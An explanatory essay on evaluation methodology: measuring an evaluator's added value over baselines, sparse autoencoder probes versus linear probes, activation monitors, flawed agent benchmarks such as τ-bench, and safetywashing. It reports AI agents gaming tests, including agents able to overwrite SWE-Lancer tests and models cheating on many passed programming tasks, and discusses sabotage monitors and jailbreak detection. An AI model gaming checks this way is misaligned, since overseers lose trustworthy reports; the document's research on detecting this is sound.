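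Researchers should fix the baselines, the settings and the main measure before they look at any test results. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) follows a strict version of this rule in testing whether a model's activations predict later events in a story. The probes that read these activations used the same story splits and fitting procedure as the text-only methods, and the researchers chose which layer to read in advance. They counted the probes as better only if the probes beat both embedding baselines by a statistically significant margin after correction for multiple tests. They treated a win as an advantage over those baselines and did not conclude from it that the text lacked the information.

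### The definition of added value

Comparing an evaluator with each baseline in turn does not show what it adds to them. For that, someone has to fit two rules on the training data, one that uses only the baselines and one that uses the baselines and the evaluator, and score both on held-out cases:

added value = score(baselines + evaluator) − score(baselines).

Medical researchers use the same design to decide whether a new blood test or genetic marker is worth having. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* describes it as a comparison of two nested models, where the larger one contains everything in the smaller one. Psychologists call the gain in prediction incremental validity. *From Incremental Validity to Decision Utility* (2026) applies the idea to intelligence tests in schools, which already have grades and achievement tests. An intelligence test may predict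 later achievement well and still add little to what the school already knows.

An invented example shows how an evaluator can tie with a baseline and still add information. Suppose each method's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread for harmful and harmless outputs, and let d be the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A gap of 1.19 gives an AUROC of 0.80. If two methods both have gap d, and their scores have a correlation of ρ within each class of outputs, the best combination of the two has a gap of

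d · √(2/(1 + ρ)).

With no correlation the gap grows to 1.68 and the AUROC to 0.88. With a correlation of 0.9 the AUROC rises only to 0.81.

| Invented case | Each baseline alone | Evaluator alone | Baselines together | Baselines and evaluator | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tie, with unrelated errors | Word counts 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| A tie, with nearly the same errors | Word counts 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
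| A win over each baseline, with no new information | Length 0.75, word counts 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.00 |

In the last row, length and word counts are unrelated within each class and together reach 0.86. The evaluator is a slightly noisy mixture of the two, so it beats each of them but adds nothing to the pair. This can only happen with several baselines. An evaluator that clearly beats a single baseline must add something to it, because a rule combining the two could ignore the baseline. But with few training cases, a combined rule can do worse than the baselines alone, since it has one more weight to estimate.

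Li, Wu and Cui (2026), in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, report a case in which a method added information to a baseline that outperformed it. They used linear probes to predict how many separate statements human annotators would find in a sentence. The sentence's length in tokens (words and pieces of words) correlated better with the human counts than the probes did. But after they controlled for length, the probes still correlated 0.40 to 0.49 with the human counts. They also tested the probes on 2,341 pairs of sentences that had the same length but different counts. The probes put 67 to 71 percent of these pairs in the right order, which length could not do because it was the same within each pair.

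### Measuring the uncertainty

Added value is often small, so it needs a confidence interval. The two rules are tested on the same cases, and a difficult set of cases will lower both scores. Separate intervals for the two scores ignore this and make the difference look less certain than it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the baselines score 0.83 and the baselines with the evaluator score 0.85, each with a standard error of 0.015. The separate 95 percent intervals run from 0.80 to 0.86 and from 0.82 to 0.88, so they overlap heavily. If the errors of the two scores have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is only

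0.015 · √(2(1 − 0.9)) = 0.0067,

and the interval for the added value runs from about 0.007 to 0.033.

A paired bootstrap handles this without estimating the correlation. The researcher draws a new test set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, scores both rules on it and records the difference. After a thousand or more draws, the middle 95 percent of the differences gives the interval. *Auditing Semantic and Relational Reliability in Open-Vocabulary Human-Object Interaction Evaluation* (2026) uses 2,000 draws and scores every model on the same resampled images in each draw.

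Each draw has to consist of independent units. If 50 prompts have 20 responses each, the researcher should draw prompts and keep all the responses to each one together. If the results for two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 responses provide about as much information as 95 independent ones (1,000/(1 + 19 × 0.5)), so drawing single responses would make the interval far too narrow.

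This procedure accounts for chance variation in the test set but not in the training set. *OSCAR* (2026), on correcting rankings of AI models, accounts for both by drawing clusters of prompts 200 times and refitting the models on each draw. On one dataset, an intermediate model reduced the prediction error (log loss) by 0.1414 compared with a simpler one. The full method reduced it by only another 0.0005, with an interval from −0.0015 to 0.0011. Comparing the full method with the simplest model alone would have credited it with the intermediate model's improvement as well.

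Medical statisticians have argued about how to test nested models, such as a regression with and without a new marker. The marker can be a statistically significant predictor without significantly raising the AUROC. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* argues that it makes no sense to require both, because both test whether the marker adds any predictive information, and recommends testing the marker within the regression. DeLong's test, the usual one for comparing two AUROCs, divides their difference by its estimated standard error and treats the result as normally distributed. That works for two separate markers, but when a new marker contributes nothing, the two nested models give almost identical scores and the normal approximation fails. Neither test shows whether a gain is large enough to matter, so the size of the gain on held-out data, with its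 interval, is more useful than a p-value alone.

### Sparse autoencoders compared with simple probes

Research on sparse autoencoders shows how much the choice of baseline can change a conclusion. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that re-describes a model's activations as many separate features. It approximates a list of activations x as

x ≈ Σ_j z_j d_j,

where each d_j is a fixed direction and z_j measures how strongly feature j is present. There may be tens of thousands of features or even a million, but training keeps nearly all of the z_j at zero for any one piece of text. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts where its value is high. A well-known one represents the Golden Gate Bridge.

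Many researchers hoped that a probe using a few meaningful features would be less likely than an ordinary linear probe to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The autoencoder computes these features from the activations, so they cannot contain any information that the activations lack, and any advantage has to come from making the right pattern easier to learn.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on sparse autoencoder features with five methods applied directly to the activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network. They used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. For each method with settings to tune, they tried ten configurations.

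Kantamneni and colleagues' main measure imitates a practitioner who, for each task, picks the method with the best AUROC on validation data and uses it on the test data. They did this once with only the five ordinary methods available and once with the feature probes added. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked a feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding the probes slightly lowered the average test score.

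The researchers had expected the features to help more in four hard conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5 percent, mislabelled up to half of the training examples, and tested on data that differed from the training data. With scarce or unbalanced data, adding feature probes to the toolkit did not meaningfully improve results at any setting. With wrong labels or shifted data, validation scores would have been a poor guide to test performance, so the researchers compared a feature probe directly with logistic regression, and it did no better. In one example of shifted data, a feature that recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English scored only 0.64 on French translations of the texts.

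The toolkit measure is fair for someone who will use a single method, but it differs slightly from the added value defined above. It is based on choosing between methods without combining their scores, so it would not capture the gain in the first row of the invented table, where two equally good methods make different errors.

A further experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues showed how a weak baseline can make a method look successful. When the feature probes used only the last token of each text, they beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets. When they used the highest value of each feature anywhere in the text, they did so on 19.6 percent of a sample of 60 datasets, but the baselines still used only the last token. The researchers then added a baseline that could also use the whole text, and used validation data to choose between the versions. After that change, the feature probes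 beat the baselines on only 8.7 percent.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reached a similar result on detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. Linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new prompts. Probes on a single autoencoder feature did worse. Probes on five or more features came close on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data helped, but not enough to match the linear probes.

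The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because of this experiment and partly because of other studies and problems. The autoencoders' features did help the team find and remove formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, and removing them may have helped the linear probes too. The two studies are not fully independent, since they share two authors and both rely mainly on Gemma models, but Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on a Llama model.

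*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, ICML 2026) used baseline autoencoders in which some parts kept their random starting values or stayed close to them during training. If the standard measures reflect what an autoencoder has learned, these baselines should do much worse than fully trained autoencoders. The best baseline scored 0.87 for how well a language model could describe its features, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. The baseline scored 0.69 on classification with a single feature, compared with 0.72, and 0.73 on editing facts in the model, compared with 0.72.

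The most successful version was only partly random, because its directions could change during training as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. That limit lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction unrelated to its starting point. Autoencoders whose directions never moved did worse on some measures, so the measures do reflect some learning. These autoencoders explained 58 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 85 percent after full training, and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing facts. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the measures and not of sparse autoencoders in general.

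### Replies from defenders of sparse autoencoders

The main reply is that these experiments tested the wrong claim. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the negative results come from tasks where the concept is already known, and an ordinary probe is hard to beat when there are labelled examples of that concept. They argue that autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts nobody has specified, such as what makes readers click on a headline. A linear probe cannot serve as a baseline for that task because it cannot produce a list of candidate concepts.

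Work on discovery still needs its own baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoder features to find wrong labels in a grammar dataset, and to find that AI-written text in another dataset tended to end with a full stop. They later found both problems with logistic regression, though it took more effort. Commenting on the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks mentions an exercise in finding a model's hidden flaws where searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline.

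Marks also argues that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better probes, because the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that could be false however good the features are. Marks sees more promise in cases where no labels isolate the unwanted concept, such as removing the influence of gender from a classifier that guesses people's occupations from their biographies. Later, deleting gendered words also did well on that task. Marks accepts that this weakens the example as evidence, but still thinks the approach could work where no list of words would.

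Another objection is that Kantamneni and colleagues probed layer 20 of the model for every task because the baselines did best there. A few features might capture a concept neatly at a different layer. A poor choice of layer harms an ordinary probe less, because the probe can combine thousands of activations that are each weakly related to the concept. Using layer 20 therefore favours the baselines, though nobody has shown by how much. A fairer toolkit would include every method at several layers and use validation data to choose among them.

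Uneven comparisons can favour either the baseline or the more complex method. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and found that many of the results are hard to compare because the studies differ in their baselines, data and feature selection. In one study of steering a model towards a chosen language, a simple method scored 84.5 on ordinary activations and 42.3 on autoencoder features, but the two versions acted on different layers, so the features may not explain the whole gap. There is fairly strong evidence that current autoencoders add little when labelled examples of a known concept are available, but much weaker evidence on whether they are the best tool for discovery.

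### How to read a win, a tie or a loss

A reported gain is hard to interpret unless the baseline is named. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a planted suggestion had changed a model's answer. For one model, the monitor's AUROC was 0.96. Asking the model, without any training, gave 0.64, so the monitor's gain over that baseline was 0.32. But a score based on how strongly the model preferred one answer to the other reached 0.92, and a monitor trained on the same conversation in a different format, without access to the original activations, reached 0.95. The gain that depends on the original activations is therefore about 0.01. It was larger for examples where paraphrasing the input changed the model's behaviour, so a small average gain can still matter to a user who cares about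 those cases.

An evaluator can also appear to beat a baseline because the baseline was measured badly. Mishra and colleagues compared activation monitors with the models' own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. The better monitors caught 44 percent of harmful prompts, while refusals caught 32 percent. But the researchers had identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, and part of the gain came from prompts that the models had refused in other words. Label leaks, where the construction of the test reveals the answers, can also produce false wins.

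The first thing to check after a tie is the confidence interval. A difference of zero with an interval from −0.08 to 0.08 leaves room for a useful improvement, whereas an interval from −0.005 to 0.005 probably does not. It helps to decide the smallest worthwhile gain before the test. If both methods are close to perfect, as on some of DeepMind's prompts, the test is too easy to separate them. If the interval is narrow and the test is hard enough, the added value shows whether to use both methods or only the cheaper one. Some errors can be more serious than others, so a tie on average does not always settle the choice.

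An evaluator that loses to a baseline may still be worth using alongside it, as Li and colleagues' probes were. If it also adds nothing to the baseline, there is little reason to use it for that task, unless it needs fewer labels or costs less. Before giving up on it, its developers can check whether they tuned it properly and gave it the right inputs, provided they make the same effort for the baseline. They should also repeat the comparison under the conditions where the evaluator will be used. If a monitor loses to a word-count baseline on familiar prompts but beats it on reworded ones, the better choice depends on which kind of prompt the monitor will receive.

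## Checking that the test cannot be passed without the ability it names

Comparing an evaluator with baselines only makes sense if the test measures the ability it names. Researchers should check this first, because a flaw in the test affects every score on it. They can run a baseline that cannot have the ability, such as an agent that takes no action or a classifier that sees only part of each question. If this baseline scores well, a high score on the test is not by itself evidence of the ability. An evaluator that beats the baseline may only be better at exploiting the same flaw.

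### An agent that does nothing

τ-bench (tau-bench) is a benchmark for AI agents that handle customer service. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight. The agent has a written company policy and tools for looking up and changing records in a database. At the end, a program compares the database with the one a correct solution would have produced. On some tasks it also searches the agent's messages for required information.

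Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that these impossible tasks made up 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks. An agent that returns only empty responses also leaves the database unchanged, so it passed all of these tasks. It scored 38 percent on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35 percent.

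The main problem is that an agent with no ability at all can score 38 percent. Its win over GPT-4o is less important, because the three-point lead is less than two of the 50 airline tasks, and a copy of the benchmark's code repository, *τ-bench*, lists another GPT-4o agent at 42 percent.

Suppose an agent scores 50 percent, which sounds like half the job. If it passes all the impossible tasks, they account for 38 of its 50 points. It has then solved only 12 of the remaining 62 points, or about 19 percent. In general, if the agent scores s and the do-nothing agent scores b, the share of the other tasks that the agent has solved is

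(s − b) / (1 − b).

The formula assumes that the agent passes every impossible task, and many agents do not. Of the 26 entries on Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, 13 scored below 38 percent, so they must have failed some tasks that an empty response would have passed. An agent built on DeepSeek R1 cost about $30 to run and scored 10 percent. One of the Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored exactly 50 percent. If it passed every impossible task, it solved 19 percent of the others, but if it failed every impossible task, it solved 81 percent of the others. Reporting separate scores for the impossible tasks and the others would show how many of the others it solved.

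Refusing an impossible request is a real skill, so the 38 points are not all worthless. An agent that looks up the ticket, finds the rule and explains it to the customer deserves to pass, but the grading program gives the same credit to an agent that never replies.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues used this case and many others to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has two main conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has solved the task. A benchmark needs both for a pass to be evidence of the ability. Under these conditions, a task that a capable agent cannot pass is also flawed.

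Developers check task validity by confirming that the tools work, clearing away anything left over from earlier tasks, and blocking the agent's access to the answers. They freeze the environment so it doesn't change after release. They also write an automatic solver to show that each task can be solved, and look into odd results, such as agents that succeed only on the hard tasks.

The checks for outcome validity depend on how the benchmark grades its tasks. If it searches the agent's answer for certain text, the agent should not be able to pass by listing every possible answer. If a language model does the grading, someone has to measure its accuracy and consistency. Tests of computer code need to cover unusual inputs. A comparison of final states should accept every correct result and be complex enough that trivial changes do not pass. A third part of the checklist covers reporting, including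 comparisons with suitable baselines.

The two conditions overlap in practice. Zhu and colleagues use τ-bench as an example of poor task validity, but most of the checks it fails are listed under outcome validity. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, problems with outcome validity in seven and gaps in reporting in all ten. The table gives some of the flaws they measured.

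| Benchmark | Ability it is meant to test | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Customer service | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks, and printing the whole database passes one other task | An agent can score 40 percent without the ability |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100 percent without solving any task |
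| KernelBench | Writing code for graphics processors | The tests change the numbers in the inputs but not their shape or layout in memory | Correctness looks about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Using websites | On tasks with no answer, the AI judge accepts an empty reply, and text matching ignores irrelevant extra content | Scores are 1.4 to 5.2 percent too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Using a computer | Websites changed after the release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks | One agent's score is 28 points too low |

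A do-nothing agent would have exposed only some of these flaws. It would fail KernelBench, for example, because it would produce no code. Developers therefore need several crude agents, each designed to try a different way of passing without the ability.

### The later repairs of τ-bench

Most repairs of τ-bench have dealt with wrong answers in its key. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) rechecked the airline and retail tasks at Amazon and released a corrected version. In one airline task, the key required the agent to give a $150 certificate to a customer whose flight was delayed. Cuadron and colleagues read the policy as allowing this only after the agent had changed or cancelled the booking, which this customer did not want. Princeton researchers went further with *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks.

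Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, adopted many outside corrections, including Amazon's, in a new version called τ³-bench. Barres, one of the benchmark's developers, says it was released on 18 March 2026. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) reports that this version changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks.

These corrections help capable agents that failed under the old key, but they do not necessarily stop the do-nothing agent from passing, and some may help it. In Amazon's corrected version of the certificate task, the right solution is to look up the customer and issue nothing. An agent that does nothing leaves the database in the same state, so it matches the new key but would have failed under the old one.

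Zhang, Bai and colleagues (*Veritas*, 2026) tested a version of the benchmark that included banking tasks and so probably dates from after the March repair. On 24 airline tasks, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged. On 23 of these, the grader checks only the database, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks. These 23 tasks are close to half of the airline tasks, and more than the 19 that made up Zhu and colleagues' 38 percent.

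Cao found another problem that the repair didn't fix. The policy lets passengers with basic economy tickets upgrade their cabin, and it lets passengers in other cabins change flights. It doesn't say whether a passenger may upgrade in order to change flights. The new version allows this in one task and forbids it in another, through instructions specific to each task instead of a clearer policy. Cao judged seven airline tasks to be ambiguous in similar ways. GPT-5 passed 32.1 percent of its attempts at them, compared with 64.5 percent on the other tasks. Seven tasks is a small sample, and two other models showed a gap of only about five points, but an agent can clearly lose marks here for interpreting the rules reasonably.

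### Hallucination detectors and long answers

The labels have been the weak point in tests of hallucination detectors. A hallucination is a fluent but false statement by a language model, and a detector scores each answer by how likely it is to contain one. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Having people read thousands of answers is expensive, so many researchers have labeled them using ROUGE, a measure of word overlap designed for summaries.

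The common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in an answer and in a reference answer, with gaps allowed. If this sequence has L words, the answer has m words and the reference has n, the score is

2L / (m + n).

Researchers typically label an answer a hallucination if it scores below 0.3. But the number of matching words cannot exceed the length of the reference, so any answer more than about 5.7 times as long as the reference scores below 0.3, regardless of its content. If the reference is "Marie Curie", a 12-word answer that correctly names her scores at most 4/14, or 0.29, and is labeled a hallucination.

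*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much this matters. The researchers labelled answers by two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to questions from three datasets. They labelled each answer once with ROUGE and once with a language model that compared its meaning with the reference. Three people also checked 200 of Mistral's answers. Their labels had an agreement score of 0.72 with the language model's labels and only 0.14 with ROUGE's, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE's score would be higher on an ordinary sample.

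The table gives the average AUROC of six detectors with each set of labels, and the correlation between each detector's score and the length of the answer.

| Detector | Llama: ROUGE labels | Llama: judge labels | Llama: correlation with length | Mistral: ROUGE labels | Mistral: judge labels | Mistral: correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.84 | 0.737 | 0.570 | −0.42 |
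| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.31 | 0.679 | 0.633 | −0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.44 | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.63 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.83 | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.89 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.76 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.80 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | −0.19 | 0.678 | 0.544 | 0.31 |

With the better labels, all six detectors did worse on Mistral's answers, but three did slightly or moderately better on Llama's. The biggest drop was for the perplexity detector, which measures how improbable a model found its own answer. Its score fell from 0.852 to 0.584 on one dataset of Mistral's answers. The researchers report this as a 45.9 percent drop, which is relative to the lower score; relative to the higher score, it is 31 percent. Since 0.5 is chance, the detector lost about three-quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

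The new labels also changed which detector looked best. With ROUGE labels, effective rank scored highest for Llama and Eigenscore for Mistral, which both use patterns in the activations. With the better labels, semantic entropy scored highest for both models. This method samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they differ in meaning.

Eigenscore and effective rank both rise strongly with length. Length accounts for 68 to 80 percent of the variance in Eigenscore (the squared correlation). A detector like this will look good when long answers automatically count as hallucinations. Repeating sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no information, raised the measured AUROC on one dataset from 0.852 to 0.964. However, length does not explain every change in the table. Perplexity was strongly correlated with length on Llama's answers, but its score there barely changed.

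The researchers then used length as a detector, with the better labels and five example answers in each prompt. The average length of several sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral. For Mistral, this beat four of the five detectors in the comparison, all except semantic entropy (0.732). For Llama, it beat only effective rank, and the best detector, perplexity, reached 0.784. Length is therefore a strong baseline, but the claim that it rivals complex detectors is much better supported for Mistral than for Llama.

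Length predicts errors even when the labels don't depend on ROUGE, because these models' wrong answers tend to be longer. This link comes from the models' behavior rather than from a label leak, which would come from the test's design. A detector that relies on length may work well until someone uses it on a model that writes long, accurate answers. ROUGE labels add an artificial link between length and error, and a test that uses them cannot separate it from the real one.

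The researchers tried four other similarity measures, including BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words instead of their spelling, but all four agreed less with the language model's labels than ROUGE did. Showing the models example answers helped, at least for Llama, because its answers then looked more like the references. The gap between the two sets of labels fell from 0.127 to 0.029 for effective rank, but it was still 0.161 for perplexity on Mistral's answers.

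### Baselines that see only part of the question

Even if every label in a test is correct, the wording of the questions can contain clues to the answers. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The task should require both sentences, but in 2018 Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on the second sentence alone, and it still did better than chance by using clues in the wording. Poliak and colleagues found the same kind of problem that year.

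In a partial-input baseline, a researcher removes whatever the ability requires and trains a classifier on the rest. For a reading test, that might mean hiding the passage and keeping the questions. If the classifier still scores above chance, it must be using clues that don't require the ability. The shuffled labels described in the previous section cannot detect these clues, because shuffling also breaks the link between the clues and the answers.

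Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, looked for leaks in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for language models. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really reacting to cues from people.) Their classifiers saw the whole question, but only as counts of words and word pairs or as measures of readability and vocabulary. They measured success with Cohen's κ,

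κ = (observed accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy),

which has the same form as the correction for τ-bench, with chance in place of the do-nothing agent. With two equally common answers, a κ of 0.2 means being right 60 percent of the time, and 0.6 means 80 percent.

The classifiers scored above 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks, and above 0.6 on two of those, one about corporate lobbying and one about spatial reasoning. Language models did about equally well on the predictable and unpredictable benchmarks, so the predictable ones were not just the easy ones.

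How serious a high score from a word-count baseline is depends on the ability being tested. Word counts don't show whether a cup is inside a box, so a high score on a spatial reasoning test is a clear warning that the test can be passed without spatial reasoning. But if the task is to judge whether a law affects a particular industry, the vocabulary may be legitimate evidence. Before running the baseline, researchers need to decide which clues a competent person would be entitled to use.

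### Whether the evaluator used the shortcut

A high baseline score shows that an evaluator could have passed the test without the ability, but not that it did. Suppose a simple clue in the wording gives the right answer to 800 of a test's 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the wrong answer to the other 200. One model ignores the clue, understands the questions and gets 80 percent of each group right. Another model always follows the clue and also scores 80 percent overall, as does a word-count classifier that has found the clue. On the 200 questions where the clue is misleading, the first model gets 160 right and the second gets none.

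Pacchiardi and colleagues made this kind of comparison with 44 language models. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on questions that the simple classifiers had answered correctly. The evidence was moderate, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.09 after correction for multiple tests, and it was weaker or absent for the other seven families of models. The models might also have done better because the predictable questions were easier. The researchers say their results are not conclusive.

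The classifiers learned their clues from labelled questions in the same benchmark. A language model that answers without such training may have had no chance to learn those clues, unless its training data included the benchmark or something similar. The leak matters more for a classifier or monitor that developers have trained on the benchmark's own examples.

*Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors* (Debsarkar and Nahata, 2026) found that a word-count classifier outscored 20 of 24 models on a standard test for monitors that look for sabotage. The paper does not show that any monitor relied on the same shortcut.

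Changing the clue while keeping the question the same gives much stronger evidence. In 2019, Niven and Kao found that BERT, an early language model, was using words such as "not" to pick the right answers on a test of understanding arguments. When they rewrote the questions so that these words no longer helped, the models they tested did poorly. A model that had understood the arguments should have done about as well as before.

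### Repairing the test

The right fix depends on which part of the test lets an agent pass without the ability. In τ-bench that part is the grading, so correcting the answer key does not solve the problem. On impossible tasks, the grader could require the agent to look up the relevant booking and tell the customer why the request fails. Developers who can't change the grader can drop these tasks, or report them separately alongside the score of an agent that does nothing.

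If the labels are wrong, researchers can have people check a random sample and then correct the labelling method. If a clue such as length reveals the answer, they can balance the test so that right and wrong answers have the same range of lengths, or compare only pairs of equal length. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend varying and balancing every feature of the questions that should not affect the answer, as psychologists do in experiments. Balancing only deals with clues that somebody has thought of, so it is worth training a new classifier on the balanced test to see whether any other clues remain.

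Zhang and colleagues check a grader more broadly, using four kinds of attempt. The grader should pass a correct solution and one that differs from the reference in some harmless way. It should fail an empty attempt that does nothing and a solution with one step missing or one detail wrong. They ran these checks on 146 airline and banking tasks, and the grader got all four right on 89. On 33 others, it rejected the empty attempt but accepted at least one that was slightly wrong. On average, it rejected only 53 percent of the slightly wrong attempts at these tasks. A benchmark can therefore fail an agent that does nothing and still give full marks for incomplete work.

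No fixed set of crude baselines can find every shortcut, because capable agents find new ones. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing attempts at five sets of tasks in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. On one programming benchmark, they found that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had cheated on 24 percent of the passed tasks they compared, its later model Fable 5 on 73 percent, and the next version, Fable 5.1, on 11 percent, though the test conditions differed between models.

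Luo and colleagues found that blocking one known shortcut can leave the same answers available by another route, so they treat repair as ongoing. After each repair, they have agents try the task again, inspect any new passes and confirm that an honest solution still gets full credit. If nobody passes honestly after the repair, they do not count the task as ready for use.

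## Comparing safety benchmarks with a general capability score

A test can avoid the flaws described in the previous section and still add little to what its users already know. A general capability score is the natural baseline for safety benchmarks, because their developers claim to measure something other than capability. If the score ranks models in nearly the same order as a safety benchmark does, the benchmark adds little to a comparison of those models, and a company can improve its result just by training a more capable model.

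### The safetywashing study

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared a wide range of safety benchmarks with this baseline in *Safetywashing*, their word for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

They started with a table that had a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 capability tests, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They standardised each column and found the first principal component, which is the set of weights (with squares that add up to 1) that makes the weighted sum of the 12 scores vary as much as possible between models. If B_ij is the standardised score of model i on test j, and w_j is the weight of that test, the model's capability score is

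c_i = Σ_j w_j B_ij.

This single number accounted for 71 percent of the variance in the 12 tests. Finally, they scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and calculated each benchmark's Spearman correlation with the capability score. A Spearman correlation compares ranks, so it equals 1 whenever two scores put the models in the same order.

| Intended subject | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
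|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Supervising models that know more than people | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Supervising models that know more than people | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Handling deliberately tricky text | ANLI | 0.82 |
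| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three types of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Behaving ethically in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP, three subjects | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues called anything below 0.40 low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. With 26 models, these correlations are rough estimates. Even if the models were independent, the 95 percent interval for a correlation of 0.40 would run from about 0 to 0.7, and the interval for 0.80 would run from about 0.6 to 0.9.

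Ren and colleagues considered benchmarks that correlate negatively with capability hard to use for safetywashing, because a company cannot raise these scores by making its model more capable. But a benchmark's added value depends on the size of the correlation, whatever its sign, and capability is still a strong baseline for some of these benchmarks. For example, it predicts the ranking on WMDP about as well as the ranking on QuALITY.

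The formula for a score can determine how much it depends on capability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the correlation for another measure, RMS calibration error, was only 0.20. The Brier score adds the squared calibration error to the average of p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that are right at a given level of confidence. A model that is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, as is one that is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time. Their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09 (lower is better), so the more accurate model wrongly appears better calibrated.

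The GPQA result is a weaker criticism than it seems. GPQA is a set of very hard science questions, intended by its developers for experiments on supervising models that know more than people do. These experiments are meant to measure how much a supervision method helps. A model's own accuracy on the questions measures its capability, and the correlation of that accuracy with other capability tests cannot show whether the supervision works.

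### Newer models and benchmarks

The 2024 figures describe models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, which are long out of date. More recent studies support the main warning but make the division between good and bad benchmarks less clear. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked the models quite differently.

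This complicates Ren and colleagues' recommendation to design benchmarks that don't correlate with capability. Random numbers would also meet that condition. Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, and Desai and colleagues' results suggest also checking whether the benchmark agrees with other measures of the same property.

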